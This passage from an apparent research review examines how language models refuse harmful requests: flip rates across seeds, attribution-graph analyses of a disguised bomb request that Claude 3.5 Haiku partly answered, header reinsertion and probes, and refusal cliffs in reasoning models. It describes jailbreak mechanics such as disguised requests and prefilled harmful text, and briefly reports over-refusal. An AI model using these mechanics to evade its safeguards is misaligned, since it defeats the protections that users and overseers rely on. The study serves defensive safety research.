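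### Flips between repeated answers

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how consistently four models responded to 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt with five random seeds, the numbers that start the sequence of random choices, at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its five answers at the same temperature did not all have the same label.

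| Prompts that flipped | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Flips mostly became more common as the temperature rose, though in Qwen3-8B they levelled off after 0.3. Larsen did not use truncation, so these figures show the effect of temperature more directly than Howard and colleagues' do.

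Prompts that flipped seldom produced both outright refusal and full compliance. Across all 20 answers to each prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped. The rate fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance. These figures imply that 13.5% of prompts varied only between refusal and partial compliance, 7.1% varied only between partial and full compliance, and 4.3% produced both outright refusal and full compliance.

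Partial answers may therefore often come from requests where the model's behaviour is unstable. That fits the idea of a rule near its limit, but a model that had learned to give partial help could also vary in how much it gave. Which answers count as partial also depends on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a second judge, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both labelled. In the most common disagreement, Llama labelled an answer a refusal and Claude labelled it partial compliance.

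### Numerical noise and inconsistent judges

Flips can occur at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random sampling, because computers round the results of their calculations and the order of the operations can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the result is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

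Software that runs language models usually processes several requests together, and the make-up of this batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the batch size and the number and type of graphics processors can all change greedy answers. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial APIs are not deterministic at temperature 0 either.

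Most differences between repeated runs don't affect whether a model refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, only 12% to 58% of greedy answers were identical when the researchers repeated a run, but the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Among the models Larsen tested, Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical greedy answers to 73.4% of the prompts, whereas Qwen2.5-7B did so for 17.6%.

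Some apparent flips come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could label the same text differently each time. Among prompts with five identical answers, it gave inconsistent labels for only 1 of 643 with Llama, but 9 of 154 with Qwen2.5. At least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 are therefore judge errors. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 51 of the 81. The same calculation for Llama gives only 1 or 2 of about 45 flips, so most of Llama's flips come from real differences in the text.

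### A weak rule or an unclear request

Rounding errors and random seeds can decide whether a model refuses, but they don't explain why the two outcomes were close enough to flip. The rule may be weakly enforced, so that the model classifies the request as prohibited but makes refusal only slightly more likely than compliance. Or the rule may be firmly enforced, but the model classifies the request as borderline. Both cases could produce the same text.

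Larsen's results suggest that unclear requests account for many of the flips. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. One copyright request produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones. Even someone who strictly refused to reproduce protected texts would have to decide how many lines of a song were too many, or whether a summary was acceptable.

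This evidence is limited because Larsen called the analysis exploratory, the categories were assigned by keyword search, and few prompts were about self-harm. Copyright requests also differ from the others in ways unrelated to rules. For example, a model may be able to reproduce only part of a song, which would lead to partial answers even if no rule prohibited full ones.

Prompts with obviously alarming words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable (the correlation was 0.18). That could mean the models had clearer rules for these requests, or that they reacted to the words themselves.

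Larsen looked only at the text of the answers, so the study can't separate weakly enforced rules from unclear requests. Researchers could separate them in open models by comparing prompts that flip with prompts the models always refuse. If the harm signal before the answer was equally strong in both groups, but refusal had a smaller lead in the prompts that flip, weak enforcement would be the better explanation. If the harm signal was intermediate in the prompts that flip, the model would more likely have been unsure whether the request was harmful.

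### Why frequency says more than one answer

A single answer shows whether the model refused once, while many answers show how strongly it tends to refuse. In the two-outcome example, the lead of the refusal's logit can be calculated from the probability p of refusing:

lead = T · ln(p / (1 − p))

At temperature 1, a model that refuses 60% of the time has a lead of 0.4, and one that refuses 99% of the time has a lead of 4.6. Sampling one answer from each would most likely produce two refusals, so a single test would often miss this large difference.

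Larsen estimated how often a small sample of answers would misrepresent how Llama-3.1-8B usually responds. At temperature 0, one answer matched the most common label among all five answers in 98.7% of cases. At temperature 1, one answer matched in 90.3% of cases, and the majority of three answers matched in only 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the answers being tested were among the five that determined the most common label.

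A model that refuses ten times in a row could still fail to refuse up to about 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. Far lower rates matter in a large service, where a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts will fail about 100 times in a million such requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore recommends estimating how many failures to expect in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of an unwanted behaviour for each test query and uses the highest probabilities to predict the risk at a larger scale.

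How often a model refuses also matters when people share its strange answers online. Suppose a model with a strong rule fails to refuse 1% of the time and one with a weak rule fails 40% of the time (invented figures). If someone tries a request once and the model answers it, the likelihood ratio is 40 in favour of the weak rule. But if someone tries it 100 times and posts only a failure, the model with the strong rule had a 63% chance of failing at least once, and the one with the weak rule was almost certain to. The ratio is now only about 1.6, so the post is weak evidence unless readers also know how many times the model refused.

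## Answers that turn back or end early

Models rarely start to comply with a request and then refuse it. The causes researchers have found for such answers only partly match the weak-enforcement reading, even though the answers look as if a rule took effect a few words too late. Answers that simply end early are even harder to interpret, because little evidence links stopping early to refusal.

### How often answers turn back

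Howard and colleagues looked for comply-then-refuse answers among 8,512 refusals that seven open models gave under greedy decoding. They found 31, or 0.36%. In 29, the model refused before giving any of the requested content, usually right after offering to help. In the other two, it gave part of the content first. The explicit refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the answer.

All but one of the 31 answers came from Llama-3.1-8B and two small versions of Google's Gemma 4. The Gemma models repeatedly used a template that offers help with a topic, mentions safety guidelines and then declines. In those answers, the offer is probably part of a learned way of refusing, rather than an attempt to help that a rule interrupted.

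Models refused the prompts behind the 31 answers less reliably than most. In Howard and colleagues' sampling test at temperature 2, 104 of the 310 new answers to these prompts were coherent non-refusals. But the rate was similar for all the refusals whose openings their detector had not recognised, ranging from 21% to 40% depending on the model. Any unusual opening may be a sign of a less stable refusal, and an initial offer of help doesn't seem to be a much stronger sign than the others.

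The count probably misses some answers, because every answer stopped at 128 tokens and a later refusal would not appear. This may not matter much, since 30 of the 31 refusals began within the first 64 tokens. A bigger problem is that Howard and colleagues examined only answers that at least two of three judge models had labelled as refusals. One judge uses the definitions in *WildGuard* (2024), under which an answer that helps with some parts of a request and declines others is a refusal. Even so, the judges may have labelled an answer as compliance if it gave most of the harmful content before declining, and such answers would be the most relevant to the weak-enforcement reading.

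Models can also turn the other way, from refusing to helping. Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tested a model on 110 harmful requests after fine-tuning it on harmful examples. The model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9 for 68 of the requests, but it still produced harmful content for 52 of those 68. Qi and colleagues had found that a refusal opening usually leads to a safe answer, even in base models. The harmful fine-tuning seems to have weakened this link, so a model's first words don't always determine the rest of its answer.

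### How attribution graphs work

To explain why a model turns back, researchers have to trace what caused particular words in its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their main tool was the attribution graph, which takes five steps to build and test:

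1. Train a replacement model that imitates the parts of the original that process information within each token position. It does this with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as weapons or the start of a sentence.
2. Run a prompt through the replacement model. Add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever its results differ from the original's, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between token positions.
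3. Pick a word in the output and work out which features contributed to it, either directly or through other features. In the resulting graph, the nodes are features and the lines between them are their effects on one another.
4. Remove the nodes and lines that contribute little, and group features with related meanings.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

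The last step is needed because the graph describes the replacement model, which is only an approximation of Claude. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it also can't explain what caused them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, so their findings show what can happen inside a model but don't measure how often it happens.

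### A refusal that came with a new sentence

When a user asks plainly how to make a bomb, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses from the first word. According to the attribution graph, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for harmful requests, which make Haiku more likely to begin with "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a disguised request, in which the model had to work out the dangerous word for itself. Haiku wrote the word, gave one sentence of basic information about making a bomb, and then said it could not provide detailed instructions. The researchers' account of this answer has five stages:

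1. Haiku put the hidden word together from separate pieces, each of which made part of the output more probable. The graph shows no point at which the pieces formed the concept of a bomb before the word was in the text, so nothing marked the request as harmful.
2. Once the word was there, two features related to harmful requests became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their peak levels for the plain request. Haiku went on to restate the request ("To make a bomb"), mostly by copying and following grammar.
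3. The restatement brought the features for making a bomb to about 80% of their level for the plain request. Even so, the probability of starting a refusal at this point was only about 5%.
4. Just before the first specific detail, about 30% of possible continuations avoided it with a vague phrase. After that detail, Haiku was very likely to continue until the end of the sentence or clause.
5. At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests and for new sentences together promoted the word "However", and the refusal followed.

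To find out why the refusal didn't come sooner, Lindsey and colleagues strongly activated a feature for making a bomb just after Haiku wrote the hidden word. This activated features for harmful requests and could make Haiku refuse immediately, but activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. Haiku had apparently represented the topic without connecting it to the user's request for instructions.

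The researchers also suppressed the features for new sentences. When they held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly, but when they let the patterns change, it continued to help. The new-sentence features therefore matter for the refusal, but much of their effect goes through attention, which the graphs can't show. A simpler test also supports the account: the disguise became somewhat more effective when the prompt led Haiku to write without sentence breaks.

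Other models may behave similarly. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2025) found that models tended to refuse only after finishing the harmful sentence they were writing.

Haiku's answer contains two different failures. At first, the model had no sign of harm to act on, so it misapplied its rule, if it had one. After the restatement, the features that represent bomb-making were active and Haiku continued anyway, which is better described as weak enforcement. This second phase lasted less than a sentence. A reader could not tell from the text alone where the first failure ended and the second began.

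When the disguise was changed slightly, for example by replacing one innocent word with another, Haiku was very likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request. The original answer may therefore reveal more about that particular prompt than about how firmly Haiku usually refuses such requests. In most of the answers that Howard and colleagues counted, by contrast, the refusal came before any content.

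### A refusal that misdescribed the request

A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described preliminary work on a related case, in which Haiku refused a more simply disguised version of the bomb request. The attribution graph for this refusal contained no features specific to making a bomb, which implied that the verb "make" hardly mattered.

The researchers tested this by keeping the disguise but asking how to detect a bomb. Haiku refused this harmless question too, saying it did not provide advice about "creating explosives or weapons". When they asked the same question without the disguise, Haiku answered with safety advice.

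A graph for the word "creating" suggests how the error arose. The answer had begun "I do not provide", so the next words had to name something Haiku would decline to provide. Features for refusing and for bombs together made "creating" a likely choice. When the researchers suppressed the features for bombs, Haiku instead declined to help with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups". When they suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", the actual subject of the question.

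The graph contains no sign that Haiku had classified the question as a request to make explosives, which is what the refusal would suggest if read as a report of an internal rule. The refusal was right about the topic, but Haiku apparently named an activity that fitted the sentence, regardless of what the user had asked. Haiku kept refusing because of the same pressure towards a coherent sentence that had kept it helping in the first case.

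The reasons a model gives for refusing can still be informative. When Lee, Breck and Arditi added a feature for scams to Gemma's vectors, Gemma refused and mentioned scams. A refusal can accurately name a concept that is active in the model but be wrong about what the user wanted.

Anthropic's researchers did not find out what triggered the refusal. When they traced the features for harmful requests back to their causes, they mostly reached error nodes, which have no interpretation. They speculate that the disguise resembled jailbreaks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training. If so, Haiku may have learned something like a rule against disguised requests, and a reader could not have discovered it from the refusal, which mentioned only explosives and weapons.

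### Bringing refusal back partway through an answer

Haiku began to refuse at the start of a sentence. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) brought refusals back at almost any point in an answer by reinserting the assistant header, the control tokens that normally mark where the model's answer begins.

To get long harmful answers for their tests, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. They then gave other models the beginning of one of its answers, as if those models had written it, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. On a standard set of harmful requests, 25 tokens of harmful text lowered the open models' refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

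In the first version of the method, software pauses the answer at regular intervals, inserts the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these tokens contain a refusal, the answer ends there. Otherwise, the software discards them and the original answer continues. In the second version, the software applies a linear probe to the model's vectors at the inserted header, so the model doesn't write any extra tokens. The software stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

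The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused, or the software stopped its answer, after 500 tokens of harmful text. Each column covers a different set of harmful requests.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Extra training to refuse partway through | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Reinserted header | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
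| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Probe at the reinserted header | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The header also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. On harmless questions with alarming words, the first version stopped 6.2% of Gemma's answers and the probe stopped 0.4%, so these gains did not come from stopping every answer.

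Zhang and colleagues also compared probes for harm at different positions in the conversation. Probes at the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate on conversations they had not been trained on, and consistently better than probes at the last token the model had written. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart immediately after the prompt. As the answer grew longer, they became easier to separate at the header and harder to separate at the last written token. Probes also worked much better at header tokens than at an ordinary line break, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the header's advantage.

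*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also supports the idea that these formatting tokens matter. It reports that features for refusal were most active on the control tokens at the end of the prompt, and much less active when the researchers left those tokens out. The models also refused less without them, but the study attributes this partly to the unfamiliar format.

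Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an innate sense of harmfulness, which the header unlocks. The results also have a more modest explanation. The header marks the start of an answer, where ordinary safety training has most of its effect. When the header appears again, the model may simply do what it learned to do at the start of an answer, now with hundreds of tokens of harmful text as additional evidence.

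Either way, the model could still refuse. But the experiment doesn't show that a harm signal was active while the model was writing. The model may have identified the text as harmful only when it processed the header, just as it did when the researchers asked it directly. The weaker results at the last written token are consistent with this, although a linear probe could also miss a signal present in another form.

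Some models were better at detecting harm than at refusing. In a DeepSeek model, reinserting the header was less effective, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful text. The probe also worked after the researchers fine-tuned models on harmful answers, stopping about 90% of harmful continuations in Gemma-2 and nearly all in Llama-2. As in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the models retained information about harm after losing the tendency to act on it.

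The results without any intervention count against the weak-enforcement reading's claim about visible evidence. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma could still refuse when the header was inserted. Without the header, enforcement was about as weak as it could be, yet Gemma almost never turned back to refuse. If this is typical, the most weakly enforced rules leave no hesitation in the text, and an answer that complies and then refuses suggests that enforcement was still fairly strong.

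One limitation is that another model wrote the harmful text, so the tested models had not started to comply on their own. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing ordinary jailbreaks, where each model wrote its own answer. When they checked Gemma-2-9B's answers with the probe every 25 tokens, the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from over 50% to 2%.

### When a model ends its own answer

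Apart from cut-offs by filters and length limits, an answer ends when the model produces the end-of-turn token, which has to compete with every possible continuation. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, expresses this competition as a margin:

m_t = z_t,end − max_{v ≠ end} z_t,v

Here z_t,v is the logit of token v at step t, and "end" is the token that ends the output. Under greedy decoding, the answer ends at the first step where the margin is positive.

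With random sampling, the model can also stop when the margin is negative. If, for illustration, the end-of-turn token had a 1% probability at each of 100 steps, the answer would end within those steps 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. Truncating the sampling distribution would normally prevent this.

The margin shows when a model stops, but not why. Dräger notes that researchers do not understand what determines when a model stops, and studied this in small networks with a simple task. Each network read a sequence of eight symbols, copied it two, three or four times as instructed, and then had to produce an end token.

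One type of network seemed to keep a countdown. Its internal states were similar whenever the same number of tokens remained, however many copies the instruction specified. To test whether this countdown controlled the ending, Dräger changed the state between two copies to resemble one with one fewer copy to go. The network stopped one copy early, and the entire output was correct for 94.4% of new sequences. A second type of network learned the same task but timed its ending differently.

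An earlier paper, *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), also found information about endings inside small networks that processed sequences of nested brackets. These sequences can end only when every bracket is closed, and a simple classifier could accurately determine from a network's internal state whether a sequence was allowed to end.

These results make it plausible that chat models also represent how close they are to finishing. But the networks were tiny and their task involved no refusals, so the results provide no evidence about prohibited requests.

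Evidence linking early endings to refusal is thin. Kim and colleagues studied "termination tokens", but these are full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, which end a sentence rather than the whole answer. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B ended its output immediately after a harmful question, which is closer to what would support the weak-enforcement reading. However, their results list this model separately from its instruction-tuned version, so it was probably a base model. If so, the early ending would not reflect safety training. The empty replies from commercial models in *Harm or Humor* (2026) don't help either, because they came mainly from blocks by the provider.

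Refusing and stopping early could be strongly correlated simply because refusals are short. Howard and colleagues tested a method that steers the first two tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's answers towards those of a safer model. On one set of requests that the model had answered under greedy decoding, the method produced refusals about 63% of the time, and the median length fell from the 128-token limit to about 30 tokens. Changing the opening was enough to bring the end-of-turn token forward.

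A better test would compare harmful and harmless answers in which the model had started to help. Researchers could measure the probability of the end-of-turn token at the end of each sentence, then suppress the refusal direction and measure it again. If suppression made the model less likely to stop partway through harmful answers but not harmless ones, refusal would be contributing to the early endings.

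Without such a test, an answer that stops after a complete sentence is weak evidence for a rule. An answer that breaks off mid-sentence, like the padlock reply that ends with "Next, insert the", is probably even weaker evidence. Haiku's behaviour suggests that models tend to finish a sentence before they change course, so the software around the model is more likely to have caused a mid-sentence break.

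### Leaving a conversation and refusing a request

Some models can end a whole conversation, not just their own turn. Since 2025, Claude Opus 4 has had a tool for this, which it may use only as a last resort. Its written instructions rule out using the tool if the user may be at risk of suicide or violence. Research suggests that leaving a conversation is at least partly separate from refusing a request.

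Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, let models leave a conversation by calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or saying they wanted to leave when a message asked them. In continuations of real conversations, the models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. These figures are probably too high, because some departures were false positives and the models were continuing conversations that other models had started. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

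In up to 13% of the conversations, depending on the model and method, the model left without refusing. Jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often. Across many models, the refusal rate did not predict how often a model left. Models sometimes left for reasons unrelated to prohibited content, for instance after a user correctly pointed out a mistake.

Some of these figures are approximations. A model that calls the tool or writes the set phrase may produce nothing else, so there is no answer to classify as a refusal. For these two methods, Ensign and colleagues measured leaving and refusing separately for each prompt and multiplied the results:

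P(leaves without refusing) ≈ P(leaves) × P(does not refuse)

The formula is correct only if refusing and leaving are independent for a given prompt. Suppose a model refuses half the time and leaves in exactly those cases. The true rate of leaving without refusing is then 0%, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

A small follow-up study looked for the difference inside Gemma-3-12B. Each test began with a harmful request, which the model either refused or answered. A second message then presented itself as a well-being check and asked whether the model wanted to continue or leave. From about 16,000 such conversations, the study computed two directions from the model's vectors at the end of the second message:

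- For leaving, it used only conversations in which the model had complied, and subtracted the average vector when it continued from the average when it left.
- For refusing, it used only conversations in which the model continued, and subtracted the average for compliance from the average for refusal.

At first, each direction affected both refusals and leaving. The study then found a sparse-autoencoder feature that strongly changed how often Gemma left but hardly affected refusals. Removing this feature's contribution from the refusal direction produced a direction that changed refusals but hardly affected leaving.

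The separation between refusing and leaving is less clear-cut than it sounds. The study chose the feature because it affected leaving and not refusing, so part of the result follows from that choice. It also applied the two directions at different points in the conversation, steering refusal during the first reply and leaving during the second. The results cover only one model and one way of leaving.

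The feature that made Gemma leave was most active on formal explanatory text, such as definitions and policy documents, with no obvious link to harm or discomfort. This suggested that explaining a choice might affect the choice. To test this, the researchers changed only the instructions in the second message. When Gemma had to explain its decision, it left more than twice as often as when an explanation was optional. When the message forbade an explanation, the rate fell by about half.

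One possible reason is that explaining the choice leads the model to reconsider the harmful exchange, which makes continuing harder to justify. But steering with the feature did not make Gemma pay more attention to the earlier harmful text, so the mechanism remains unclear. The same harmful request could lead Gemma to stay or leave depending on whether it had to give reasons, so a model's decision to leave is weak evidence that it has a rule against the request.

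## Refusals that form or fade during written reasoning

Requiring Gemma to explain its choice made it more likely to leave a conversation. Reasoning models routinely write out their reasons in a trace before the final answer. A chat model starts to refuse or help with its first words, but in a reasoning model, refusal can form before the trace, within it, or at the handover, the few formatting tokens that close the trace and open the answer.

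### A refusal signal that falls at the handover

If a model's internal state pointed to refusal throughout its reasoning but the model then helped anyway, that would fit the weak-enforcement reading very well. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in several reasoning models. They trained a linear probe to predict refusals from last-layer vectors and called its output, a number from 0 to 1, the refusal score. Each training example contained a request, the model's reasoning trace and the tokens that close the trace, but the probe received only the vector at the last token. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

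The researchers then computed the score at every token of the prompt and the trace. The models they tested included two small ones that DeepSeek had distilled from its large reasoning model R1 by training them to imitate R1's output. In these and other models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose gradually, stayed high for most of the trace and dropped sharply over the last few tokens. The plateau was about as high as in better-aligned models from the same families. In models that did well on safety tests, such as Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking, the score dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose at the end.

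Yin and colleagues call the drop a refusal cliff. They conclude that the poorly aligned models recognise harmful requests and intend to refuse them, but that something suppresses this intention just before the answer.

### What the refusal score measures

The probe's training data make this conclusion hard to establish, because all the refusals came from harmful requests and all the other examples came from harmless ones. A probe could have done just as well by detecting harmful content rather than refusal, or by detecting a difference in style, for instance if traces about crimes contain more remarks about the user's motives.

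The score at the handover probably reflects refusal, because poorly aligned models get low scores there on harmful requests that they go on to answer, whereas a detector of harmful content should still give those requests high scores. The plateau is harder to interpret because the probe was not trained on vectors from the middle of a trace. A high score there could reflect refusal, or only the fact that the model is writing about a crime.

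The difference between safe and unsafe models doesn't settle what the plateau reflects. The probe learned to give high scores at the last token before a refusal and low scores at the last token before an answer. If the plateau reflects harmful content, it will appear in both kinds of model, and the models that comply will almost automatically show a cliff after it.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, provide a reason to doubt that the plateau is an intention to refuse. In four open reasoning models, they compared traces that ended in refusal with traces that ended in compliance. At each relative position t in the trace, they calculated

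J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / V(t)

where μ_R and μ_C are the average last-layer vectors for the two groups and V is the variation within them. The groups were well separated at the first token of the trace, much less so in the middle, and well separated again at the end. The average vectors therefore revealed least about the outcome in the part of the trace where Yin and colleagues found their plateau.

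If the plateau is a harm signal, it still supports the persistence claim, since the signal is present in models that go on to help. This interpretation would also match Hauke and colleagues' findings on unsafe medical requests that Gemma went on to answer. Descriptions of Gemma's internal vectors included safety concerns while it was still reading those requests, but never included an explicit refusal. To test this interpretation, researchers could train the probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered. If the plateau were then equally high before refusals and answers, it would not be an intention to refuse.

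### Removing attention heads and retraining

To find the cause of the cliff, Yin and colleagues also passed each attention head's output at the handover through the probe separately. A few heads strongly lowered the refusal score. Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the score, and removing 3% brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. The two distilled models had started at rates between 19% and 38%, depending on the model and the test set.

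This is causal evidence that a small part of the network makes compliance more likely, but it doesn't show that those heads suppress an intention to refuse. Removing many heads can also make a model incoherent, and an incoherent answer would count as safe. Yin and colleagues rescaled the vectors to prevent this, but they report no comparison with randomly chosen heads and no refusal rate for harmless requests.

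In another test, the model's reasoning was cut short and it had to answer at once. With less reasoning, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often. The higher refusal rate, which doesn't depend on what the probe measures, suggests that the written reasoning itself moves these models towards compliance and that the heads at the handover pass on the result.

The researchers used the cliff to choose training data for a repair. From a set of 40,000 safety examples, they fine-tuned the models on the 700 whose final refusal score fell furthest below the plateau.

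| Safety examples used | Harmful answers on JailbreakBench (8B / 7B model) | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak (8B / 7B model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |

Training on the 700 examples also preserved more general ability. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 after training on the full set.

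A little training would plausibly be enough if the models already had most of what they needed to refuse. But the comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, which might have worked just as well. It also leaves out harmless requests, which matters because Ri and colleagues found that existing safety methods for reasoning models mostly made them refuse too much.

### Opening sentences that settle the outcome

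In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied the answers that followed reasoning traces instead of relying on a probe. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers from each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help.

| Average standard deviation of scores | All answers to a request | Answers from the same trace |
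|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Answers varied less when they came from the same trace. Part of this is a sampling effect, because five answers have a lower standard deviation on average than 25 from the same source. If one answer in ten differed from the rest regardless of the trace, the standard deviation would still fall by about 38%, as much as it did for Qwen3-8B. For GPT-OSS-20B it fell by 93%, far more than sampling could explain.

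Single requests give clearer evidence. The distilled Llama model produced five reasoning traces for a request about identity theft. All ten answers sampled from each of three traces scored 0, while every answer from the other two scored 1. The model's state at the end of the prompt was the same for all five traces, so the difference must have come from the words it generated while reasoning.

To locate those words, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut a trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. From each cut, the model wrote the rest of the trace and an answer ten times. If all ten attempts had the same outcome, the text before the cut had settled it. They published results for two models, each tested on 32 requests whose outcome depended strongly on the trace. Most of the variation in outcomes disappeared early in the distilled Llama model, often after the first sentence,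 but it declined gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers then started new traces with set opening sentences and sampled 15 continuations from each. In many examples, the score depended on whether the opening presented the task as the model's own ("I'm trying to figure out how") or as someone else's request ("someone is asking me how"). The table groups the openings by this distinction and gives the range of average scores for the distilled Llama model.

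| Request | Task presented as the model's own | Task presented as someone else's request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 0.18 to 0.98 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Stealing personal information | 0.32 to 0.98 | 0.00 |
| A hoax website | 0.60 to 0.77 | 0.00 |

Some openings that mixed the two, such as one about needing to help this person write something, scored between 0.3 and 0.4. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited these associations from R1. If so, the refusals depend on a habit of phrasing, and the model's opening phrase varies by chance.

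They also suppressed a refusal direction in all four models. They computed it by comparing requests that a model consistently refused with requests that it consistently answered, all from the same harmful and borderline set. It should therefore reflect refusal more directly than a direction computed by comparing harmful with harmless requests. Suppressing it increased harmful answers, but less reliably than in the chat models Arditi and colleagues studied. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, whereas most abilities of the chat models had been unaffected. The effect on harmful answers may be somewhat larger than it appears, because unfinished outputs received a score of 0.

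### Lost at the end or settled at the start

Yin and colleagues found that refusal disappeared at the end of the reasoning trace, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the outcome was often settled at the beginning. Both studies tested the distilled Llama model, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement.

One study used resampling to measure what a model will do from a given point, while the other used a refusal score to measure what a probe detects there. Suppose a trace opens by presenting a crime as the model's own task, and every continuation from that sentence ends with the model helping. The trace would still be about a crime, so a probe that responds to harmful content would give high scores until the closing tokens. Both measurements could then be correct, but the refusal would have disappeared in the first sentence rather than at the handover.

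Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the deciding sentence only for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. There may be no such sentence when a model almost always responds to a request the same way.

Ri and colleagues studied a broader set of requests and found that they could often predict the outcome even earlier. A probe on the vector at the first token of the trace predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the token itself was hardly informative. The signal was weak over most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt.

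They also measured how much the outcome could still change. They cut reasoning traces at 20% of their length, sampled eight answers from each cut, and calculated 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This gives 1 for an even split, 0.44 if seven of the eight agree, and 0 if all do. Refusing at random half the time would give an average of 0.875, but the models averaged less than 0.2.

Their averages include many clear-cut requests, so they don't contradict the finding that the trace determines the outcome in some cases. When the researchers turned reasoning off, the usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. For the remaining requests, reasoning made three of the models comply more often and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more often.

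GPT-OSS-20B's decisions may have formed more gradually because of how it was trained. OpenAI taught it to reason about written safety policies, while the distilled models learned by imitating another model's traces. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

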